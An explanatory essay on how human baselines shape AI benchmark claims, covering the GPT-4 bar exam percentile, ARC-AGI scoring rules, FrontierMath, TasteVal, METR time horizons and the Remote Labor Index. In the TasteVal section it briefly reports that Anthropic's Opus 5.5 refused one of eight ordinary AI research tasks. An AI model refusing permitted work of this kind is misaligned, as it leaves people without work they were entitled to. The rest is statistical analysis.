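As Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) explains, the organisation that designs the exam doesn't publish the distribution of scores, so there is no official table to check the percentile against. The 90th percentile figure came from a table for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they tend to score lower than people taking it for the first time. In recent Illinois exams, 68% of candidates passed in July and only 43% in February.

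Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalculated GPT-4's position. He took the reported score as given and changed only the people compared with it:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeat takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
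| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July group still includes repeat takers, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally and score about 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice part. Excluding them lowers GPT-4 from the 68th percentile to the 62nd.

The last step removes everyone who failed. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and he estimated its spread from pass rates in New York. On this curve, about 62 of every 100 first-timers score below GPT-4, and about 30 of those 62 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those 30 leaves 70 people who passed, and GPT-4 outscores 32 of them, or about 46%. Martínez reports the 45th percentile in his detailed results and the 48th in his summary. GPT-4 therefore did better than most first-timers but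 slightly worse than the typical person who passes.

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, the two scientists behind the original figure, rejected the criticism. They told Reuters that the 90th percentile was conservative, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither argument answers the main objection, that February candidates are mostly people who have already failed. The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer, since the model scored 27 points above the most common pass mark. Their draft paper was mainly about the score, as Reuters noted, and gave the percentile only in a footnote. In the abstract of the final version, Katz, Bommarito and Gao compare GPT-4's score of 297 with the pass marks.

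The right row of the table depends on the claim. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez as recommending a comparison with first-time candidates in general, or with those who pass if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Even people who pass are an imperfect stand-in for lawyers, because they prepared for months and practising lawyers would probably do worse if they had to sit the exam again without notice. Candidates also gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile is weaker evidence of legal ability than it would be in a competitive exam.

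Martínez also retested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions. It answered 75.6% correctly, almost exactly the original result. With a bare instruction to answer the question, it got 70.9%, and with more detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those two scores rank at the 64th and 87th percentiles. Changing the prompt therefore moved GPT-4's rank on this part by 23 percentile points, nearly as much as the 26-point difference between comparing it with February candidates and comparing it with those who passed.

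The written score is less certain. The graders were lawyers but had no training in marking this exam, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers instead of using the official marking guide. If their scores were nine points too high, GPT-4's rank on the written part would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th.

### A scale for the whole world

Every row in the bar exam table uses a narrow comparison group. Romero and colleagues' logarithmic scale instead sets a question's level by how few people worldwide could answer it. With a base of 10, each additional level means a tenth as many people can answer, so a question that half of humanity can answer has level 0.3, and one that only one person in eight billion can answer has level 9.9. This would put the typical person and the record holder on the same scale.

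One example comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Students received a formula linking the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and had to work out how fast he walks if each step is 0.80 metres long. Only 19% of the students got it right. If the students tested represented the world, the level would be −log<sub>10</sub>(0.19), or 0.72.

The sample doesn't represent the world's population, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to adjust the 19% for factors such as age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school. An estimate of 8% would move the question up to level 1.1, and an estimate of 4% would move it up to level 1.4.

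The level also depends on the base, which differs greatly between abilities. Romero and colleagues get a base of about 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and about 32 for the amount of material a task involves. With a base of 1.7, the same 8% would put the walking question at about level 4.6. There is little evidence for some of these bases. For social reasoning, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, so questions rated harder appear easier for people, probably because there were too few examples at the higher levels.

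The language models were much better on some tests than on others at predicting a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, such as women or students from one country. Romero and colleagues also checked how well the subgroup's unadjusted success rate predicted the whole group's. The table shows both for ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, and TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the true rates.

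| | Language models | Subgroup's rate, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR, average error | 3 to 4 percentage points | 7 points |
| ICAR, correlation with the true rates | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS, average error | 12 to 16 points | 13 points |
| TIMSS, correlation with the true rates | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR the models roughly halved the error. On PISA their average error was 9 to 11 points. On TIMSS only two of the five models had a smaller error than the unadjusted rate, and all five were worse than it at matching the pattern of easy and hard questions. Using the unadjusted rate for TIMSS would have been about as good and much simpler.

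The TIMSS averages combine very different results for different countries. The correlation between predicted and real results was about 0.59 in a group that includes the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02, or almost none, in a group that includes Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. A world scale has to work for the second group too, and most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the models did best.

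None of these checks covers people who never took such a test, including adults with little schooling. Nobody knows the true success rate for the world, so the error of that last step can't be measured directly, but the models' disagreement gives some idea of it. For the PISA questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's world estimates differed from the reference rates by 13 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1's by 33. If both models answered the same questions, their estimates differed from each other by at least 20 points on average. With a base of 10, the difference between 10% and 30% is about half a level.

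High levels are also hard to measure. People who guess on a four-option multiple-choice question are right a quarter of the time, so even a question that nobody understands would have a success rate of about 25%. Without a correction for guessing, its level could hardly exceed 0.6. School tests can't provide much evidence about questions that only one person in 100,000 can answer, and comparisons with the best people would need such questions.

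Even a perfectly measured world scale would set a low bar for many purposes. As Romero and colleagues acknowledge, the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI may reach "human level" more easily than it would against educated, healthy adults, the kind of sample Google DeepMind's researchers propose. Hardly anyone in the world could pass an American bar exam, so GPT-4's score, which was slightly below that of the typical successful candidate, would be above the 99th percentile of the world's population.

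## What happens when the best person on each task sets the bar?

A baseline made from the best human result on each task sets a very high bar, far above the low one set by a scale based on the whole world's population. Readers can easily mistake it for one person's score. The clearest case is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests whose published "human" figure has had three different meanings since 2019.

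### Two testers and a crowd

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge.

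The early human figures came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles reserved for competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between them they solved every puzzle, so pooling even two people gave a higher score than either had alone. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) concedes that no official human baseline for the hidden puzzles had been collected under consistent conditions.

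*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online crowdworkers on the 800 public puzzles. Most participants got five random puzzles and three attempts at each. The average success rate on the 400 public evaluation puzzles was 64.2%. About a quarter of the participants in that part of the study left before the end. Counting the puzzles they skipped as failures lowers the average to 55.9%, and counting them as solved raises it to 68.9%. Even 68.9% is almost 30 points below the two original testers' scores, although the public evaluation puzzles have generally proved easier than the private ones.

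About ten people from the same crowd tried each evaluation puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 98.8% of cases. LeGris and colleagues print this much higher figure beside the human average and label it the human "best". Nobody scored 98.8% on the evaluation set, since each person saw only a handful of its puzzles. The gap was wider on first attempts alone, with an average of 47.8% and a "best" of 95.8%.

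A pooled score of this kind depends heavily on how many people try each puzzle. If a share *p* of people can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of *n* random people solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 30% of people can solve each puzzle on a test, one person scores 30% on average, two people pooled score 51%, and ten score 97%, with no change in anyone's ability.

In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 88% on another hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first result above the "nominal human baseline". The score was far above the crowd's average but below those of both original testers. By November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5%, according to *Results*, the scoreboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. That is about equal to the crowd's pooled score,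 so the choice of baseline hardly matters any more for these puzzles.

### One hundred per cent by design

ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, kept the format but used harder puzzles. This time Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. If a puzzle had several test grids, one correct grid was enough at this stage. After further checks, Chollet and colleagues reported that people had solved 100% of the puzzles.

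That 100% follows from the entry rule, which admitted only puzzles that at least two people had solved. It is good evidence that untrained people can solve each puzzle, which is what the designers wanted to establish. But no single person scored 100% on the full set, and the average participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 test grids in the study.

Individual people had much lower success rates. They solved 62% of the grids they attempted across all candidate puzzles, and 66% across the puzzles that survived selection, or 75% if each puzzle counts equally. These averages include the easy puzzles that the designers moved into a public training set. The AI scores on the leaderboard come from the semi-private evaluation set. On that set, the chart of solvers per puzzle implies that an average of just under five people solved each puzzle, out of the nine or ten who typically tried, so the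 average tester solved roughly half.

The two-solver rule also lets in some puzzles that most people can't do. The table assumes that ten random people try a puzzle independently.

| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | Chance that at least one of ten solves it | Chance that at least two of ten solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

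A puzzle that only one person in five can solve will usually pass. If ten new people try it, there is a 38% chance that fewer than two will solve it. Repeating the study with new volunteers would therefore probably give a figure below 100% for the same puzzles.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. A writer could use the 100% bar to say that AI still trails humans, or could say that AI solves nearly twice as many puzzles as the average tester. The comparison with the average tester is more informative for a single system, because both figures describe how one test-taker performs.

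### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 small games with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, usually over six or more levels of increasing difficulty. The score depends on how few moves the player needs as well as on whether they finish. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each completed level:

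level score = (human baseline moves / AI's moves)<sup>2</sup>

If the human baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. Within a game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, so an AI that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

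The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), justifies squaring the ratio by noting that a simple ratio would give half marks for taking twice the human number of moves. It originally set the baseline on each level at the second-fewest moves that any tester needed, one place short of the best. Because testers are ranked separately on each level, different people can set the bar on different levels, as they would with a best-per-task baseline.

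At launch the foundation announced that people could solve 100% of the games while the best AI scored 0.37%. The Decoder warned in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that the two figures are on different scales. The human 100% means that at least two people finished each game, regardless of how many moves they took. An AI that finished every game in twice the baseline number of moves would score 100% by that rule but 25% on the scale used for AI.

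momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their statistics to get a striking result. The complaint about the two scales is fair. The squared penalty, however, explains little of the AI's low score. ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. If that cut-off is five times the baseline, then replacing the square with a simple ratio can raise a score at most fivefold, which would take 0.37% to less than 2%. An AI that matched the baseline on the first level of every six-level game, and did nothing else, would score 4.8%. The models of March 2026 really were poor at these games.

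### From the second-best player to the median

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical report lists 486 people and 414 candidate games. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. Around ten people tried a typical game, and the developers revised or left out any game that fewer than two people finished. The researchers excluded people who rushed through many games with little effort.

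After the launch, ARC Prize found that the second-best run was sometimes lucky. On at least one level, players had to make a blind choice at the start that determined whether they could reach the lowest possible number of moves. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player as the baseline for each level on 14 April 2026. The same day, it also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that a player who did very well on most levels could make up for a weak one.

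ARC Prize reports the effect of both changes as a single figure, a rise of 0.5 percentage points for people and AI alike. Nobody can work out from this how much was due to the new baseline, because the two changes affect each other. Suppose that the second-best player needed 10 moves on a level, the median player 16 and an AI 15:

| | Maximum 100% | Maximum 115% |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player as baseline | 44% | 44% |
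| Median player as baseline | 100% | 114% |

Raising the maximum adds 14 points here with the new baseline but nothing with the old one. To separate the effects, ARC Prize would have to score the same runs in all four ways and publish the results.

The rise was small because most models of that period completed very few levels, and a level score of zero stays at zero under any baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that even after the change, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For a system that does complete levels, the effect can be large. If the median player needs 1.5 times as many moves as the second-best, the new baseline multiplies the AI's level score by 1.5<sup>2</sup>, or 2.25, up to the maximum.

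The change made no difference on levels that only two or three people completed. ARC Prize takes the median only among people who completed the level, and when their number is even it takes the slower of the middle two. The baseline is therefore still second place with two or three finishers, but third place with four. In a public game code-named su15, only three of the 13 players got past level 4. Levels 5 to 9 carry 78% of that game's weight, and on each of them the median player and the second-best player are the same person.

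### The median of those who finish

The restriction to finishers matters for any claim about the typical person. In ARC Prize's published data for its 25 public games, players completed the last level in 145 of 342 plays (42%). In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player among everyone who tried never completed the last level and would score zero on it.

If a share *f* of players finish, and non-finishers rank below finishers, the median finisher stands at about the 1 − *f*/2 point of the whole group. With *f* at 42% that is the 79th percentile. The exact position varies from game to game:

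| Game | Players | Finished | Rank of the baseline player on the last level | Share of all players beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6th | 40% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 5th | 62% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 4th | 67% |
| wa30 | 14 | 5 | 3rd | 79% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 2nd | 86% |

On the last level, the baseline player did better than about 71% of the people who started the game, averaged over all 25 games. On early levels, which most players complete, the baseline is closer to the middle of the group.

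The published records also show how ordinary players would score on the scale used for AI. Ten people played ft09, which has six levels. Four completed every level, and the other six completed three, two, two, one, zero and zero. Even if everyone had matched the baseline on each level they completed, the average score would be 46% and the median 21%. momom2 estimated from the technical report's graphs that people would average between 40% and 80% on the benchmark. This estimate is rough, but it is a far better guide than "100%" to what one person would score.

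The finishing rates may understate what people could do, since some non-finishers could probably have finished with more patience. Testers prompted players to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30, and paying $5 per solved game gave players a reason to abandon hard ones.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026), a paper on another AI agent, applies the finisher-only rule to both the humans and the agent. It reports "super-human action efficiency" for the agent, which matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it cleared. The agent cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, so it matched or beat the baseline on about half of all the levels. Its overall score was 59.4%. The claim describes how well the agent plays once it has understood a level, but the benchmark mostly tests understanding unfamiliar levels.

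### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results, which differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, in a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

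The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With OpenAI's memory features and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done this. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both in the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

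The harness with OpenAI's memory features is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because a person remembers what they were thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all play under the same conditions.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with the human baseline level by level. Astra used fewer moves than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a run that used OpenAI's memory features at maximum reasoning effort and scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a separate run at the "high" setting.

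The result supports the claim that, with its memory features on, Astra learns and completes these games in fewer moves than the typical member of the public who completes the same level. If people finish the private games about as often as the public ones, Astra's lead over the typical person who tries is even larger. In the standard harness, however, Astra scores 62.7%, which is below the benchmark's own definition of human-level efficiency.

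The result does not show that Astra beats the best people. To test that, ARC Prize would have to compare Astra with the fewest moves any tester needed on each level, which the technical report calls the "best first-run playthrough". At maximum effort, Astra was also less cost-efficient than people. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while people cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most real problems lack.

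ARC Prize slightly overstates what a total score of 100% means when it describes it as matching or beating the median player's efficiency on every level. Since the April change, a high score on one level can offset a low score on another. In a five-level game, an AI that gets the maximum of 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the last to score 100% for the game, so it can take about 20% more moves than the median finisher on that level. GPT-6.2 reached a total of 100.00% in November 2026. No higher score is possible, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer show whether a later model is better.

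### Eight teams of mathematicians

Pooling people can also compensate for a gap in a human sample. The Epoch AI mathematics contest mentioned earlier took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, according to *FrontierMath competition*. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no AI tools.

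| | Problems solved, of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams combined | 8 | 35% |

The AI was less than one problem ahead of the average team and one problem behind the best. With so few problems, neither gap means much. The AI was also compared with teams rather than individuals, so even the score in the "average" row is probably higher than an average participant would have achieved alone.

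The problems covered four advanced fields, and no team had experts in all four, so the average team was weaker than a well-chosen team would have been. To correct for this, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved if any team solved it. But that gave people eight attempts at problems that several teams were equipped to solve, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI concluded that a fair human figure for the contest was between 20% and 30%, a range that includes o4-mini's score.

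Epoch AI then tried to estimate how people would do on the full FrontierMath benchmark, which has a different mix of easy and hard problems. Reweighting the results gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. The same adjustment predicts about 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore doubted the method, so the human estimates are doubtful too.

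AI results rise in the same way when evaluators pool them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that models had together solved 57% of the problems, counting every run, while the share GPT-5 solved alone appeared to level off below 50% even with 32 runs pooled. The choice of baseline now matters much less in practice for FrontierMath, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves 98% of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest group of problems.

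### The best of about three experts

*TasteVal*, the test of experimental design mentioned earlier, uses a best-per-task baseline to decide whether an AI counts as better than human experts. It came out in October 2026 and has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting the best training data for a small language model. The person or AI being tested describes an experiment, and a separate AI programmer, the same for everyone, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

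The developers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with an average of three, and the best attempt became that task's baseline. The main result is a multiplier, which is a ratio of computing times. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing time to reach a score that an AI reaches in 10, the AI's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on only the other seven barely changed the result.

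Since the whole interval lies above 1, *TasteVal* concludes that Opus 5.5 significantly outperforms the expert baseline. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also averaged above 1, but their intervals included 1. Opus 5.5 had a smaller advantage in the quality of the final result, scoring 1.14 times as high as the experts (1.01 to 1.31). It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a person.

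The average is a poor guide to any particular task, because an AI's multipliers often differ by a factor of ten or more between tasks. Opus 5.5 could have an average of 2.3 and still be behind the best expert on one or two tasks. The comparison does favour the experts in one respect, because *TasteVal* uses their best attempt on each task but averages the AI's six runs.

How far the result extends to experts in general depends on who took part, since the best of three random people could plausibly stand anywhere from the 29th to the 99th percentile. According to the appendix to *TasteVal*, the developers calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks from the existing ones, drawing new AI runs within each task, and recalculating the multipliers. They kept the human reference curve for each task fixed. This curve records the least computing time in which any of the task's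 experts reached each score. The interval therefore doesn't account for how the results might differ with other experts on the same task.

The interval indirectly reflects some of the luck in recruiting. Each task had its own experts, so an unusually strong group on one task lowers the AI's multiplier there and increases the differences between tasks, which the interval captures. It doesn't capture anything that affects all the tasks together. If the developers had tested ten experts per task, the bar would probably have been higher on every task, and redrawing the existing experts can't show how much higher. With a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 might still be ahead of the best of ten, but its lower limit of 1.15 leaves little room for a higher bar.

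## Which human baselines do evaluations use today?

The best-of-three baseline in *TasteVal* is unusual. Most evaluations compare AI with the average of a group of experts, one professional's finished work, or a standard for what a person should be able to do. Evaluators vary a lot in how carefully they produce these baselines.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. They used research on AI evaluation and measurement theory, the study of how to build sound tests, to recommend how to design, run and report a human test. They then turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to all 115 studies. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to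 measure the difference between AI and people reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. A checklist like this can only assess what a study reports, so a team that recruited carefully but didn't report how will look no better than one that recruited carelessly.

An earlier review, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), used a less demanding standard for human baselines. It judged 24 AI benchmarks on 46 good practices, one of which was to include a human performance level. A benchmark could do well on that practice by reporting a single number, regardless of whose performance it measured.

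A well-chosen group of people can still give a misleading baseline if they work under different conditions from the AI. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should describe the human participants' resources and report any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three spring 2025 reports on leading models against these rules and found noticeable gaps.

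Whether humans or AI agents score higher can depend on the time limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an early comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours for each of the same tasks, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

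### Six current evaluations

| Evaluation | Who sets the human figure | Statistic | Latest AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | PhD-level experts in each question's field | Average score: 65% | Above the experts since late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists, on questions from their own fields | Percentile among the virologists | Beam is among the highest-scoring models (November 2026) |
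| METR's time horizons | Contractors with about five years' experience | Geometric mean of successful completion times | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | One professional per project | Share of projects on which the AI wins or ties | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Microsoft's diagnosis study | Generalist physicians | Average score: 36% on very hard cases, 47% on typical emergency cases | 83% and 80% (October 2026) |
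| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch AI, as an employer | Share of its requirements met, with 100% needed to pass | 82%, Claude Fable 5.2; no model passed any task (November 2026) |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% is how often it beat or tied individual freelancers, while its 82% is its score against an employer's list of requirements.

### Averages of experts

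GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, published in 2023. Experts answering questions in their own fields got 65% right. As Margondai and colleagues note, the figure rises to 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts recognised. The 65% is the fairer baseline for an AI, since evaluators don't let the AI take back its mistakes.

The 65% average describes a panel of typical specialists, because physicists answered the physics questions and chemists the chemistry questions. A single scientist is unlikely to score that high on the whole test. For an AI that has to cover all three sciences alone, this baseline is easier to match than a best-per-task baseline, but much harder to match than the score of one typical scientist.

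Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, also uses an average as its human baseline. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. The AI's lead was smaller on more typical emergency cases, where the scores were 80% and 47%.

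In an earlier version of this research, from 2025, 21 physicians averaged 20% on 304 of the journal's cases without search engines or help from colleagues, according to Margondai and colleagues. Reference materials probably explain part of the rise from 20% to 36%, although the physicians and cases may also have differed. Both averages describe generalists working alone. A patient with a disease rare enough to appear in the journal would normally see a specialist, perhaps several, so the result doesn't show whether MAI-DxO would beat the people who usually diagnose such cases.

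An average also doesn't show the spread of scores. An AI that scores 83% is far ahead of every physician if they all scored between 30% and 42%, but not if a few scored 85%. Publishing each physician's score, without names, would show whether the AI outscored all of them.

### A percentile among virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical knowledge of laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virologists specialise, so few could answer questions across the whole field. The test therefore compares a model with each virologist separately, on questions that match that person's expertise, and reports the share of virologists the model beats.

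If a virologist answers two of ten influenza questions correctly and the model answers four of the same ten, the model beats that person. The result may differ for another virologist, who gets ten questions about herpesviruses. Matching questions to each person's specialty makes the comparison harder for the AI, because people do better on their own subject. But with only ten questions, one lucky answer can decide who wins, and this kind of luck pulls the AI's percentile towards the middle. For example, a model that is better than nearly all the virologists will lose a few comparisons by chance.

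A model can rank in a high percentile on this test and still get most questions wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' accuracy as 21.1% on the 107 of 279 questions that need no images. A model that got 40% of those questions right would be nearly twice as accurate as the experts. The other 172 questions require images, so the 21.1% can't serve as the baseline for a model that took the full test.

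### Whose hours count?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human completion time of tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, and runs the model on the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

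The people METR timed have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after eight. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours, while the ordinary average of the three times is 2 hours 20 minutes. METR leaves out the fourth attempt. If it instead counted that attempt as taking more than eight hours, the median of the four times would be three hours.

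These choices affect the AI's result, because longer human times lengthen every model's horizon. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that using ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25%. METR defends leaving out failures by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But in the original 2025 data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. When METR evaluated the people with the method it uses for models, the average participant had a 50% horizon of about one hour.

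*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI with these human success rates. An AI that completes half of all eight-hour tasks is ahead if only a third of skilled professionals complete them. The essay also points out that METR's participants had weak incentives to persist with long tasks. Their success rate is therefore a low estimate of what motivated professionals could do, and beating it would be weaker evidence that AI is ahead of them.

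The horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If a top engineer needed half as long for each task, the 27-hour horizon would be 13.5 hours in that engineer's time. METR expects top engineers and people who already know the project to be faster than its participants, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers with little background knowledge of the work.

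*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to other machine-learning tasks. Its baseline is a language model's estimate of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI assistance. METR, by contrast, allowed its participants to use language models on the RE-Bench tasks. Since people work faster with AI help, a given model would tend to get a shorter horizon from METR's baseline than from one without such help. Two models with ten-hour horizons, one measured against each kind of baseline, may therefore differ in ability.

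These choices matter less for the trend over time. If every task were counted as 25% longer, every model's horizon would rise by 25% and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and in January METR noted that most of its longer tasks had no measured human times. Individual horizons also had large uncertainty. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

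### One professional's work per project

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compare AI with one professional's finished work on each of 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project also includes the client's brief and the input files. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The freelancers they recruited had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform Upwork.

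An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It fulfils the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

The "automation rate" is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. The best agent reached 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

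With one person per project, the human sample may look hopelessly small. It isn't, because the index averages over many projects. Imagine a particular project and all the professionals who might have taken it. If the AI's work is better than that of 30% of them and the index picks one at random, the AI has a 30% chance of winning:

chance of a win = share of professionals whose work is worse = the AI's percentile on that project

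One win or loss reveals little about that percentile, but the average of many is an unbiased estimate of the AI's average percentile over all the projects. For a rate of 41.3% on the 230 private projects used for scoring, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Hiring one professional for each of 230 projects gives a better estimate of this average than hiring ten for each of 23.

Two AIs with the same average can perform very differently across projects. An AI at the 50th percentile on every project will win half its contests, and so will an AI that beats everyone on half of the projects and nobody on the rest. A company could use the second AI for half its work with no loss of quality, if it knew which half. METR found a similarly uneven pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded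 on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

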